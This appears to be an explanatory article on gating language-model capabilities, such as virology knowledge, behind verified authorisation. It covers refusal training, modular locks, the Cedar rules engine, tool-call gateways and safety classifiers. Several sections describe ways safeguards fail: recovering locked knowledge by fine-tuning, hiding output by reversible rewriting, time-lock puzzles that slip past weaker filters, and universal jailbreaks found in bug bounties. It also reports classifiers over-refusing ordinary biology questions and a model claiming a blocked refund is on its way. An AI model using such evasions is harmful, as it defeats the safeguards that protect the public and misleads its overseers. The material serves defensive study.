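# Locking capabilities inside language models behind verified authorisation

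## What it would mean for a model to be unable rather than unwilling

Access control in computer security determines who may use what, such as which hospital staff can open which records. In a large language model, it can apply to a capability, meaning the model's ability to perform a type of task, as shown by the best performance anyone can get from it. Suppose a vetted virology laboratory and an anonymous user both ask the same model why a virus culture keeps dying. The developer would like the laboratory to get a full expert answer and the anonymous user to get no more than a textbook offers.

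The same knowledge serves both good and bad ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call this a dual-use dilemma. A developer that cannot treat users differently has to provide that knowledge to everybody or to nobody.

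Developers already treat users differently, mostly by changing what the model will answer. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's documentation, reports that the model has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI did no further training for this version. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of a set of questions about biological risk, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI also describes an earlier arrangement in terms of permission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that models serving approved institutions are "permitted to provide more detailed responses" on dual-use subjects.

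In these cases the anonymous user faces an unwilling model, meaning one whose training makes it tend to refuse. Refusal training and text filters are behavioural safeguards, which restrict the model's output but leave the capability in its weights. A structural gate would instead change which parameters or computations are available for a request, regardless of how the prompt is worded. Whether such a gate can make a model unable to help depends on how the model works internally.

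### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes through the network.

In each pass, the model mostly multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of numbers. The entries in those tables are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. What the model has learned about viruses is spread across parameters that also help it write French or correct a spreadsheet formula, so there is no separate virology file that a developer could lock.

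Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer adjusts in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can reflect that the word refers to a virus named two sentences earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step then processes each token separately, multiplying its list by a large matrix, applying a simple non-linear function and multiplying the result by another large matrix. In the standard design, the MLPs hold about two thirds of each layer's parameters.

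The parameters start out random, and pretraining gives them useful values. The training software shows the model a stretch of real text and asks, at every position, what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. If the text includes virology papers, the parameters come to encode some virology, even if nobody set out to teach it, because that lowers the loss on those papers.

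Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions, and to teach that assistant to refuse some of them. They also use further training to specialise a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the predecessor of GPT-Rosalind-6 incrementally from GPT-5.5, so approved laboratories at the time used different weights from the general public.

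Two variations on the basic design matter for locks. One is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the base model stays frozen. A typical adapter adds two thin tables, with about 131,000 numbers in total, to a table of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million. Because the adapter remains separate, an operator can attach it for one request and leave it off for the next.

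In a mixture of experts, many parallel sub-networks replace the single MLP in a layer, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them for any one token. The name "expert" is somewhat misleading because, as Roland and colleagues point out, routers that learn their own assignments do not reliably separate subjects such as virology from the rest.

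### Three claims that sound alike

When a developer says that a model cannot help an anonymous user, the statement may stand for any of these claims:

- The model does not say it.
- The model's computation cannot reach certain parameters.
- The model lacks the capability.

In the example of the failing virus culture, if the developer has relied on refusal training, the anonymous user receives a polite refusal. The claim about what the model says is then true, but the claim about reach is false, because the request has run through the same parameters that would have produced the laboratory's answer. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so the same network can refuse a request from one user and answer it for another.

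The GPT-Rosalind-6 results suggest how much refusals can hide. When OpenAI took the most frequent answer from 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of the biological-risk questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 63.3%, as Infobae reported. Because the two models have the same weights, the 15-point gap is little evidence of a difference in knowledge. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate what safety training may conceal. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as indicative of high capability. The estimate is deliberately generous, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

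Now suppose the developer has put the model's specialised virology training into a separate module, a group of parameters that the operator can switch off, and the operator has switched it off for the anonymous user. No prompt can bring the module into the computation, so the claim about reach is true. But the model may still diagnose the culture correctly, because what its shared layers learned from biology textbooks and laboratory manuals may be enough.

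This happened in an experiment on a less dangerous skill. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) added a private pool of experts to an open mixture-of-experts model, trained the pool to operate software tools, and blocked it for unauthorised requests. They then tested the model on 160 problems that they had kept sealed until the end. Unauthorised requests ran none of the private experts, but the model still solved 24 problems, against 23 for authorised requests, so the private experts gave no benefit on that test. On another benchmark they raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0%, though the public model could still do half of the tasks alone. Huang and Singh therefore claim control over the added parameters, but do not claim to have removed knowledge.

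Only the last of the three claims is about the capability itself, and it needs its own evidence. Neither a refusal nor a log showing that a module stayed off establishes it. A model without knowledge of virology may still give a long, fluent but wrong answer to the question about the culture.

### Two adversaries, and fine-tuning as a test

How strong a lock must be depends on what the attacker can do. An adversary with query access can send prompts and read the outputs, but cannot access or change the weights. They can still reword a request many times, split it into harmless-looking parts, or pose as an administrator. Huang and Singh also let their adversary exploit missing or malformed permission records, and stored computation left over from another user's request. They assume that the adversary has no access to the weights, the serving software or the machine.

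Users can also pool their outputs, and *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) treats a group that does this as having everything that any member can obtain. So an approved virologist can get around any lock on the model by forwarding answers to a stranger.

An adversary with weight access, whether the weights were published or stolen, can retrain or edit them. A switch in the serving software doesn't stop this adversary, who runs the software and can turn the module on. Deleting the module before release is a stronger measure, because the adversary then has to rebuild what is missing. Vanagas and colleagues state that their gate does not withstand changes to the weights, and they confine their claims to query access. Fine-tuning services are an intermediate case, because the customer never holds the weights but can alter a copy of them.

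Fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, an attempt to draw out a capability that a model does not show by default. An adversary with access to the weights would use it for this purpose, which also makes it a useful test of whether the capability is gone. If a small amount of further training brings the capability back, most of it was probably still in the weights, because learning a subject from nothing should take much more training.

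Roland and colleagues built their test on this reasoning. They fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from the restricted subject, about half a million tokens, and kept the version with the lowest loss. In their experiments with real scientific text, the full training data contained about 40 million tokens on each restricted subject, so the test used roughly an eightieth of that amount. Any model learns something from half a million tokens, so the result needs to be compared with that of a model that never saw the subject in training. If the locked model does no better than that model after the same fine-tuning, the test has detected no remaining capability. Models that have undergone unlearning, which is later training meant to remove a capability, often recover much more.

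This test can show that a capability was present or within easy reach, but it cannot show that the capability was absent, since another attempt or more data might have recovered it. Roland and colleagues describe their budget as that of a limited adversary, and they expect that substantially more data or computing power would produce partial recovery even in models that never saw the subject. Vanagas and colleagues add a check that does not change the model's weights. They train probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to see whether the right answer is present inside a model that fails to give it.

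A lock that fails the fine-tuning test may still be useful. An adversary who can only query the model cannot use a capability in a module that stays switched off, even though the weights still contain it. Refusal training gives less assurance against the same adversary, because the capability remains active during every request and a prompt that nobody has tried yet may elicit it.

### Checking the user and enforcing the decision

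Everything so far assumes that the system knows which request comes from the laboratory. Authorisation involves checking who the user is and what they may do, and then enforcing that decision. The checking is largely administrative. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Verified authorisation depends on credentials checked outside the model, so a user can't gain permission by claiming in the prompt to be a virologist.

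An architecture can only enforce authorisation decisions. In Huang and Singh's design, the network receives a yes or no from a trusted service and opens or closes the private experts to match, treating a missing or malformed answer as no. The network cannot check whether a yes is deserved, so the gate is working as designed even when it opens for a thief with the laboratory's password or for someone the service vetted carelessly. Enforcement itself works only if every request has to go through the check.

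Even a perfect identity check cannot establish what a user intends to do, because someone with a real affiliation can still be working on a dangerous project. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

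A claim that some capability is locked therefore needs four answers before anyone can judge it:

1. What is locked: the words that come out, a set of parameters, or the capability?
2. Who decides that a request may pass, and on what evidence?
3. What did the developers or researchers measure? Huang and Singh counted how often private experts ran, whereas Roland and colleagues measured loss on text from the restricted subject, and a good result on one says nothing about the other.
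4. Which adversary does the lock withstand, one who can only send prompts or one who holds the weights?

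## A rules engine and the conditions it needs

Conventional software already enforces authorisation decisions with a rules engine, a program that checks structured fields against explicit conditions and returns a decision such as permit or deny. The decision depends only on whether the request meets the conditions, so rewording the request doesn't change it.

Cedar is an open-source rules engine from Amazon Web Services with its own policy language. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue for keeping access rules out of application code. In their example, a to-do-list program, the check for opening a list has four nested conditions, and a programmer who leaves out a single "not" changes who can open it. With Cedar, the application instead makes one call to the engine, and an auditor can read the rules separately from the program.

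### One rule, step by step

Suppose a clinician wants to open a patient's record, and the hospital allows this only for treatment and with the patient's consent. In Cedar, the hospital could write:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"clinician",
  action == Action::"openRecord",
  resource
)
when {
  context.purpose == "treatment" &&
  resource.consent == true
};
```

When the clinician clicks on the record, the application sends the engine a request with four parts:

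- Principal (who is asking): `User::"lind"`
- Action: `Action::"openRecord"`
- Resource (the thing requested): `Record::"4471"`
- Context (facts about this request): `purpose: "treatment"`

The application also supplies data about the people and things involved, in this case that Lind has the clinician role and that record 4471 has a consent field set to true.

The engine first tests the three items in the policy's opening brackets. Lind belongs to the clinician role, and the requested action matches the one in the policy. The policy names no particular record, so any record passes the third test. The engine then evaluates the conditions. The purpose equals "treatment" and the consent field is true, so the request satisfies the policy.

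Other policies may apply to the same request, including some that forbid it. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine returns Deny if the request satisfies any forbid policy, and Allow if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. Otherwise it returns Deny, so if a hospital has written no policies, the engine denies every request for its records.

### When a field is missing

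Now suppose the hospital adds a second policy, which forbids opening any record whose `restricted` field is true. The results for Lind's request are as follows:

| Fields in the request and data | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All present, record not restricted | true | false | Allow |
| Purpose is "billing" | false | false | Deny |
| Consent field missing | error | false | Deny |
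| Record restricted | true | true | Deny |
| Restricted field missing | true | error | Allow |

The behaviour in the last row can grant access by mistake. If a policy refers to a field that does not exist, Cedar reports an error and leaves that policy out of the decision. This is safe for a permit policy, because the request loses its permission, but leaving out a forbid policy removes the prohibition, and the record opens. A post on the engineering site One Cloud Please describes an application that left out a field called `viaAdminNetwork` for calls from outside the administrators' network, instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy failed with an error and Cedar allowed the call.

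The designers chose this behaviour deliberately. Cedar's documentation gives the example of an application that runs well with 100 policies and would otherwise start refusing everybody because the 101st contained an error. The engine lists any errors alongside its decision, so the application can still refuse the request. The hospital can also write the second policy so that it forbids access unless the field exists and is false. Cedar's validator, an optional check before deployment, compares policies with a schema, which describes the fields that each kind of person, record and request has. If the schema marks a field as optional, the validator requires the policy to test for its presence before using it.

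OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an older standard, handles the problem differently. It separates the decision point, which evaluates the rules, from the enforcement point, which carries out the decision. A later OASIS draft of XACML lists four possible answers: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. Under wording proposed on the OASIS committee's mailing list in 2007, a lookup that finds no value gives Indeterminate only if the rule marks the field as required. A missing field can therefore produce an answer other than Permit or Deny. The hospital still has to decide what its software does when the answer is Indeterminate, and for patient records it would presumably refuse access.

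### What makes the gate hard

The case for putting access decisions in one small component goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that some of them would use their legitimate accounts to attack it. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

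GCOS III, an operating system of the period, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that restriction, even when acting for a user. The system and its supporting software also contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely.

The checker's size matters because testing can't show that a gate is secure. Anderson's panel pointed out that a system's security is still unknown after a team tries to break into it and fails. If the checker is small enough, developers can also prove some things about it.

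*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew eight design principles from experience of this kind. Levchenko (2017) reproduced them in *Principles* for a university course in computer security. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. It also calls for caution about relying on saved decisions. If a patient withdraws consent at noon, an application that saved an "Allow" decision that morning will keep opening the record until that decision is updated.

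Cedar does not provide complete mediation by itself. Its Cedar documentation tells developers to call the engine before each operation, and if they forget the call on a page that exports records as a file, the policies do nothing there. The hospital needs a layout in which no route to a record bypasses the check. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that complete mediation and simplicity had failed to thrive, whereas least privilege had become a staple of security practice. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions that the job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake or a break-in. (Some researchers now apply the term to a language model's weights.)

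The missing-field trap illustrates another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

A hard gate also needs a protected object with an identifier and a decision that depends only on named fields. Because record 4471 has an identifier, the hospital can write a rule for it and route every attempt to open it through the engine. Cedar always returns the same decision for the same request, data and policies, but it doesn't check whether the fields are true. If the application takes the purpose from a menu, a curious clinician can select "treatment" and open the record. The role field is more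 reliable if the hospital assigns roles itself and checks who has logged in.

### What the proofs about Cedar cover

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the engine. One is a short model in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The other is the production code that applications run, written in Rust. The components that make the decision take 897 lines in Lean and 4,877 in Rust.

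The team proved seven properties of the Lean model. The engine always returns Deny if the request satisfies any forbid policy, and also if it satisfies no permit policy. The engine returns Allow only if the request satisfies at least one permit policy. The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. Selecting only the relevant policies, which saves time, gives the same decision as using the full set. A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number, as long as the request and data fit the schema. Every computation finishes. While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs in the validator.

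These proofs do not extend to the Rust code. To check that the Rust code matched the Lean model, the team generated millions of random policies, data sets and requests, ran them through both and looked for disagreements. They also tested some properties directly on the Rust code. The testing found 21 more bugs. Six of them came from tests of the parser, which reads the written policies and had no Lean model. Agreement on millions of random cases is good evidence that the two versions match, but they could still differ on a case that nobody generated.

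Cutler and colleagues also built a tool that compares two sets of Cedar policies. It translates them into logical formulas and searches for a request that one set would allow and the other would refuse. A hospital that has reorganised its policies could use the tool to confirm that access has stayed the same, or to find an example of a request that is now treated differently. At publication, they had proved the translation correct on paper but were still working on the computer-checked proof.

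Proofs about the engine do not show that the policies match what the hospital wants, and even a flawless engine will enforce a wrong policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) measures how often a language model writes correct Cedar policies. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, the model's own attempt was equivalent to that policy 66.0% of the time. This rose to 89.0% when a system returned errors from Cedar's checking tools to the model for repair.

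### Rules for a model's tool calls

Rules engines can govern language models at the point where a model acts on other software. An agent is a model that works through tools, such as a program that issues refunds or searches a database. To use a tool, the model writes a structured message that names the tool and gives its inputs, and separate software carries out the call. The message has an action and named fields, much like the clinician's request, so a rules engine can check it before the call runs.

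AWS sells a rules engine as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts agents' calls to tools and, outside the agent's code, checks each one against Cedar policies. The gateway refuses any call that no policy permits. According to AWS's documentation, it also omits forbidden tools from the list it returns to the agent.

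In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the example is a tool that processes refunds. Only the user John may use it, and only for refunds of $500 or less. The parts of the policy correspond closely to those of the hospital's:

- The principal is a logged-in user whose username must be "John".
- The action is the refund tool.
- The resource is the gateway through which the call passes.
- The context contains the inputs that the model has written, and the amount must be below 500.

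If a customer persuades the model that the manager has approved a refund of $900, the model may well write the call, but the engine compares the amount with the $500 limit and refuses. The model can't get around this by understating the amount, because the tool would then pay out the smaller sum. Claiming to be acting for John doesn't help either, provided the username comes from the login and not from the conversation.

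The example also contains a small mismatch that no proof about Cedar would catch. The stated requirement allows refunds of exactly $500, but the policy would refuse them because it only permits amounts below 500. This mistake is on the safe side because it makes the policy stricter. But AWS also lets customers write policies in ordinary English and have them converted automatically into Cedar, and they would need to check the result for errors that make a policy too permissive. The policy also checks each call separately, so ten refunds of $499 would all pass unless the developer adds a running total to the fields.

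On its security blog, AWS calls the gateway a checkpoint that the model "can't circumvent", and says that the enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through it. The first claim therefore holds only for that traffic. An agent that also has a password for the payments database and can connect to it directly can bypass the gateway, so here too the developer is responsible for complete mediation.

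Some of the fields may be estimates. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes policies that test a score between 0 and 1 from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filter. The engine compares the score with a threshold exactly, but a harmful request with a low score will pass. Free text has no ready-made field for whether it is harmful, so such a policy is only as reliable as the filter.

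Even with exact fields and no way around the gateway, the engine controls only actions. After it blocks the $900 refund, the model can still tell the customer that the money is on its way. A biology company could use the same kind of policy to stop its agent from ordering viral material or searching a restricted database for an anonymous user. But the model can answer the question about the failing virus culture in text, using what it learned in training, without making a call that the gateway could block.

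## Why free text has no fields to check

Developers usually control what a model writes, as opposed to what it does through tools, by putting a filter around it. The filter is often a classifier, a second model that reads the prompt, the answer or both and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the answer. The classifier has to infer from prose most of the facts that a rules engine would receive as fields.

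### The clinician's request in prose

Suppose Lind, the clinician who wanted record 4471, types a message to the hospital's assistant instead of clicking on the record:

> I've just taken over on ward 6. Could you go through what the woman by the window was given last spring, before I change anything? She's happy for me to know.

Most of the fields that the hospital's policy tested have gone:

| Field | Structured request | Message |
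|---|---|---|
| Principal | `User::"lind"` | Still known, from the login |
| Action | `openRecord` | "go through": display, summarise or comment on? |
| Resource | `Record::"4471"` | "the woman by the window" |
| Purpose | `"treatment"` | Hinted at by "before I change anything" |
| Consent | `true`, stored with the record | Lind's account of what the patient said |

Another model now has to infer the action, the record and the purpose. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right about 86% of the time. Passing the inferred fields to Cedar would not correct these mistakes.

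The hospital can still check the tool call that opens the record. Answering the question about the failing virus culture requires no tool call, so a filter can examine only the text of the prompt and the response.

### Four obstacles to a hard gate

A language model has too many possible outputs to list in advance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1500 possible 300-token answers. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a gate that allows only pre-approved inputs and outputs. The gate would be exact, but the model would become a large lookup table. The developer would also have to check what users could make by combining approved entries, which could take an unreasonable amount of work.

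Whether a text is harmful also depends on what it means and how someone uses it. Software can check exactly whether an answer contains a banned word, but it is harder to check whether an answer gives instructions for an illegal act, because the same instructions can take countless forms. Meaning is hard to check even in computer code, which has more definite effects than prose. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour is permitted, unless the rule permits all behaviours or none. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the difficulty of detecting malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice.

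Even a filter that interpreted every text perfectly couldn't determine how the text would be used. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is meant to stop, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. A filter that processes only a paragraph on growing a virus can't determine who will receive the paragraph.

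A user may also be able to piece together forbidden information from permitted answers. In a hospital, an age, a ward and an admission date may each be harmless to disclose, but together they can identify a patient. Glukhov and colleagues argue that filters face this problem in general, because a filter that checks each conversation separately has no record of what the user learned in others. A running total could close a similar gap in the refund policy, but answers about biology have no obvious quantity to add up. However, the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that many users will not know this, and someone who needs a model's help with virology may well lack that knowledge.

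These three obstacles affect a filter placed around the model. The developer might prefer to lock the capability inside the model, but in an ordinary network a capability has no address comparable to the identifier of record 4471. The weights that help the model explain a vaccine also help it explain a weapon, so switching some of them off would damage permitted work too. (Some researchers train networks in which a capability does get an address, by confining what the model learns from certain data to a separate module.)

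Even if a developer could sort every parameter by subject, some facts would apply to both vaccines and weapons. Forbidden tasks also draw on general skills, such as reading a protocol or calculating a concentration, and a model with those skills can use specialist knowledge that a user pastes into the prompt.

### A proof about filters that read only the output

Glukhov and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter on a model's output can separate permitted from forbidden meanings. The assumptions are:

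- The model can follow an instruction to rewrite its answer by any reversible rule.
- The user may know how to reverse the rewriting, and the filter does not know which rules the user can reverse.
- If a text is forbidden, any rewritten version is forbidden too, provided the reader can recover the original.

Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Some reversible rule then turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. The filter cannot rule out that the user will reverse the rule and recover the forbidden text, so by the third assumption it must forbid the permitted text too. This is a contradiction, so the filter must permit everything or forbid everything.

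The argument is valid, but it uses a very strict standard, under which a filter fails if a harmless-looking text could mean something else to some possible reader, however unlikely. A prison censor held to this standard could never approve a birthday card. The proof doesn't estimate how often a filter would fail or how much effort it would take to make one fail.

The first assumption was also doubtful in 2023. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models of the time often made mistakes even in arithmetic, but expected models with access to code interpreters to come closer to meeting it. Later models presumably follow such instructions more reliably, so this objection has weakened.

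The proof also leaves out two kinds of filter. One reads the prompt and the answer together, so it can see any instruction to rewrite the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not apply to this filter, although they expect the filter to remain vulnerable to forbidden content assembled from permitted parts. The other reads the model's internal activations. They did not study this kind, and they doubt that anyone could guarantee its reliability.

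They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and using established tools such as access control and user monitoring. Access control would depend less on judging each text.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter adds to the cost of every request, so developers want it to be much cheaper to run than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give another reason to expect the filter to be weaker than the model. A developer with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use it in place of the model. If the filter were that capable but not yet trustworthy, the developer would have to solve the same safety problem again for it.

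Their main theorem uses this gap in computing power to prove a limit on filters that read prompts. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open, and using more processors at once does not shorten the wait. Cryptographers have proposed them since the 1990s, but their security rests on unproven assumptions about which calculations are slow.

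The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The filter may have learned from the model's answers during training, but it cannot inspect the weights. Each harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve and the filter does not.

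Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that see both the prompt and the answer and, in this case, can run for longer than the model. They show that for any language model there is a second one, about as fast, whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. The second model's answers are still harmful by a measure of harm that they construct along with the model. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure while running.

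The theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if people can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, an output filter is trivial to build. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A laboratory protocol for a known dangerous virus is presumably easier to recognise. The theorem therefore matters less for a filter against explicit protocols than for one that has to foresee the consequences of a long plan.

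Both theorems show that a troublesome model exists, not that all models are troublesome. Ball and colleagues call the model behind their main theorem contrived, but they add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real losses. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which the attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

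Ball and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee in advance that an external filter that uses little compute will work for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make the model safe, but it still rules out a general proof like the one for Cedar. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much work an attacker would need to get useful answers out of a particular system. A classifier can still increase that work, and Anthropic has tried to measure by how much.

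### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on examples that language models generated from a constitution, a written set of rules listing permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The team had a model without refusal training write questions and answers across these categories, then added translations, paraphrases and known types of attack. Changing the policy means editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the filters.

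One classifier read the prompt. Another read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each token, predicted whether the full answer would turn out to be harmful. The software could therefore stop an answer partway through, without making users wait for the classifier to read all of it.

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and estimates that 183 of them took an active part. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it, but no report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report seemed to show a success, but it had benefited from a software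 error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. Human attackers had no chance to adapt to this version during the study, because the 3,000 hours of testing were done on the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

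The case for an imperfect filter depends partly on how many answers an attacker needs. In the prototype test, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used this result to model a long scientific process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker would get detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time. They offer the model as an illustration, and the steps may not be independent, because a method that works on one question may also work on the next. This is why they concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

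### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made three changes to the design. They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier read only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they used a probe on the guarded model's activations as the first stage.

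The probe multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

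In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which weighted its own score and the probe's almost equally. The team compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
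|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this compares the new system with the one from 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

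The evidence of greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final system in roughly 1,700 hours of attempts. But nobody found one during the bug bounty for the two-stage system without the probe either, and experts working outside that bounty later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

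Attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks of the kind that had got past the older classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions. The score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. They found little reassurance in this, since the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the score less.

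The new design also doesn't meet some of the assumptions of the impossibility proofs. The exchange classifier reads the prompt with the answer, so the strict result of Glukhov and colleagues doesn't cover it. The probe reads the model's internals, so Ball and colleagues' assumption of an external filter no longer holds. The probe also uses the results of the large model's computation with little extra computation of its own, which should narrow the gap in computing power between the two. None of this proves that the system is secure. Anthropic argues that activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs, and the evidence for this is experimental.

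### Who gets refused

An average over all traffic can hide a high refusal rate in one subject. If biology made up 1% of requests and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused one biology question in 20. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

The problem became obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with advanced biology and hacking capabilities. If a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model answered it instead. According to Constantin, this happened to almost all biology questions at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

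In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution for biology and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that this cut these switches by about 85%. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company checked that the new classifier would still generally respond to harmful and dual-use research.

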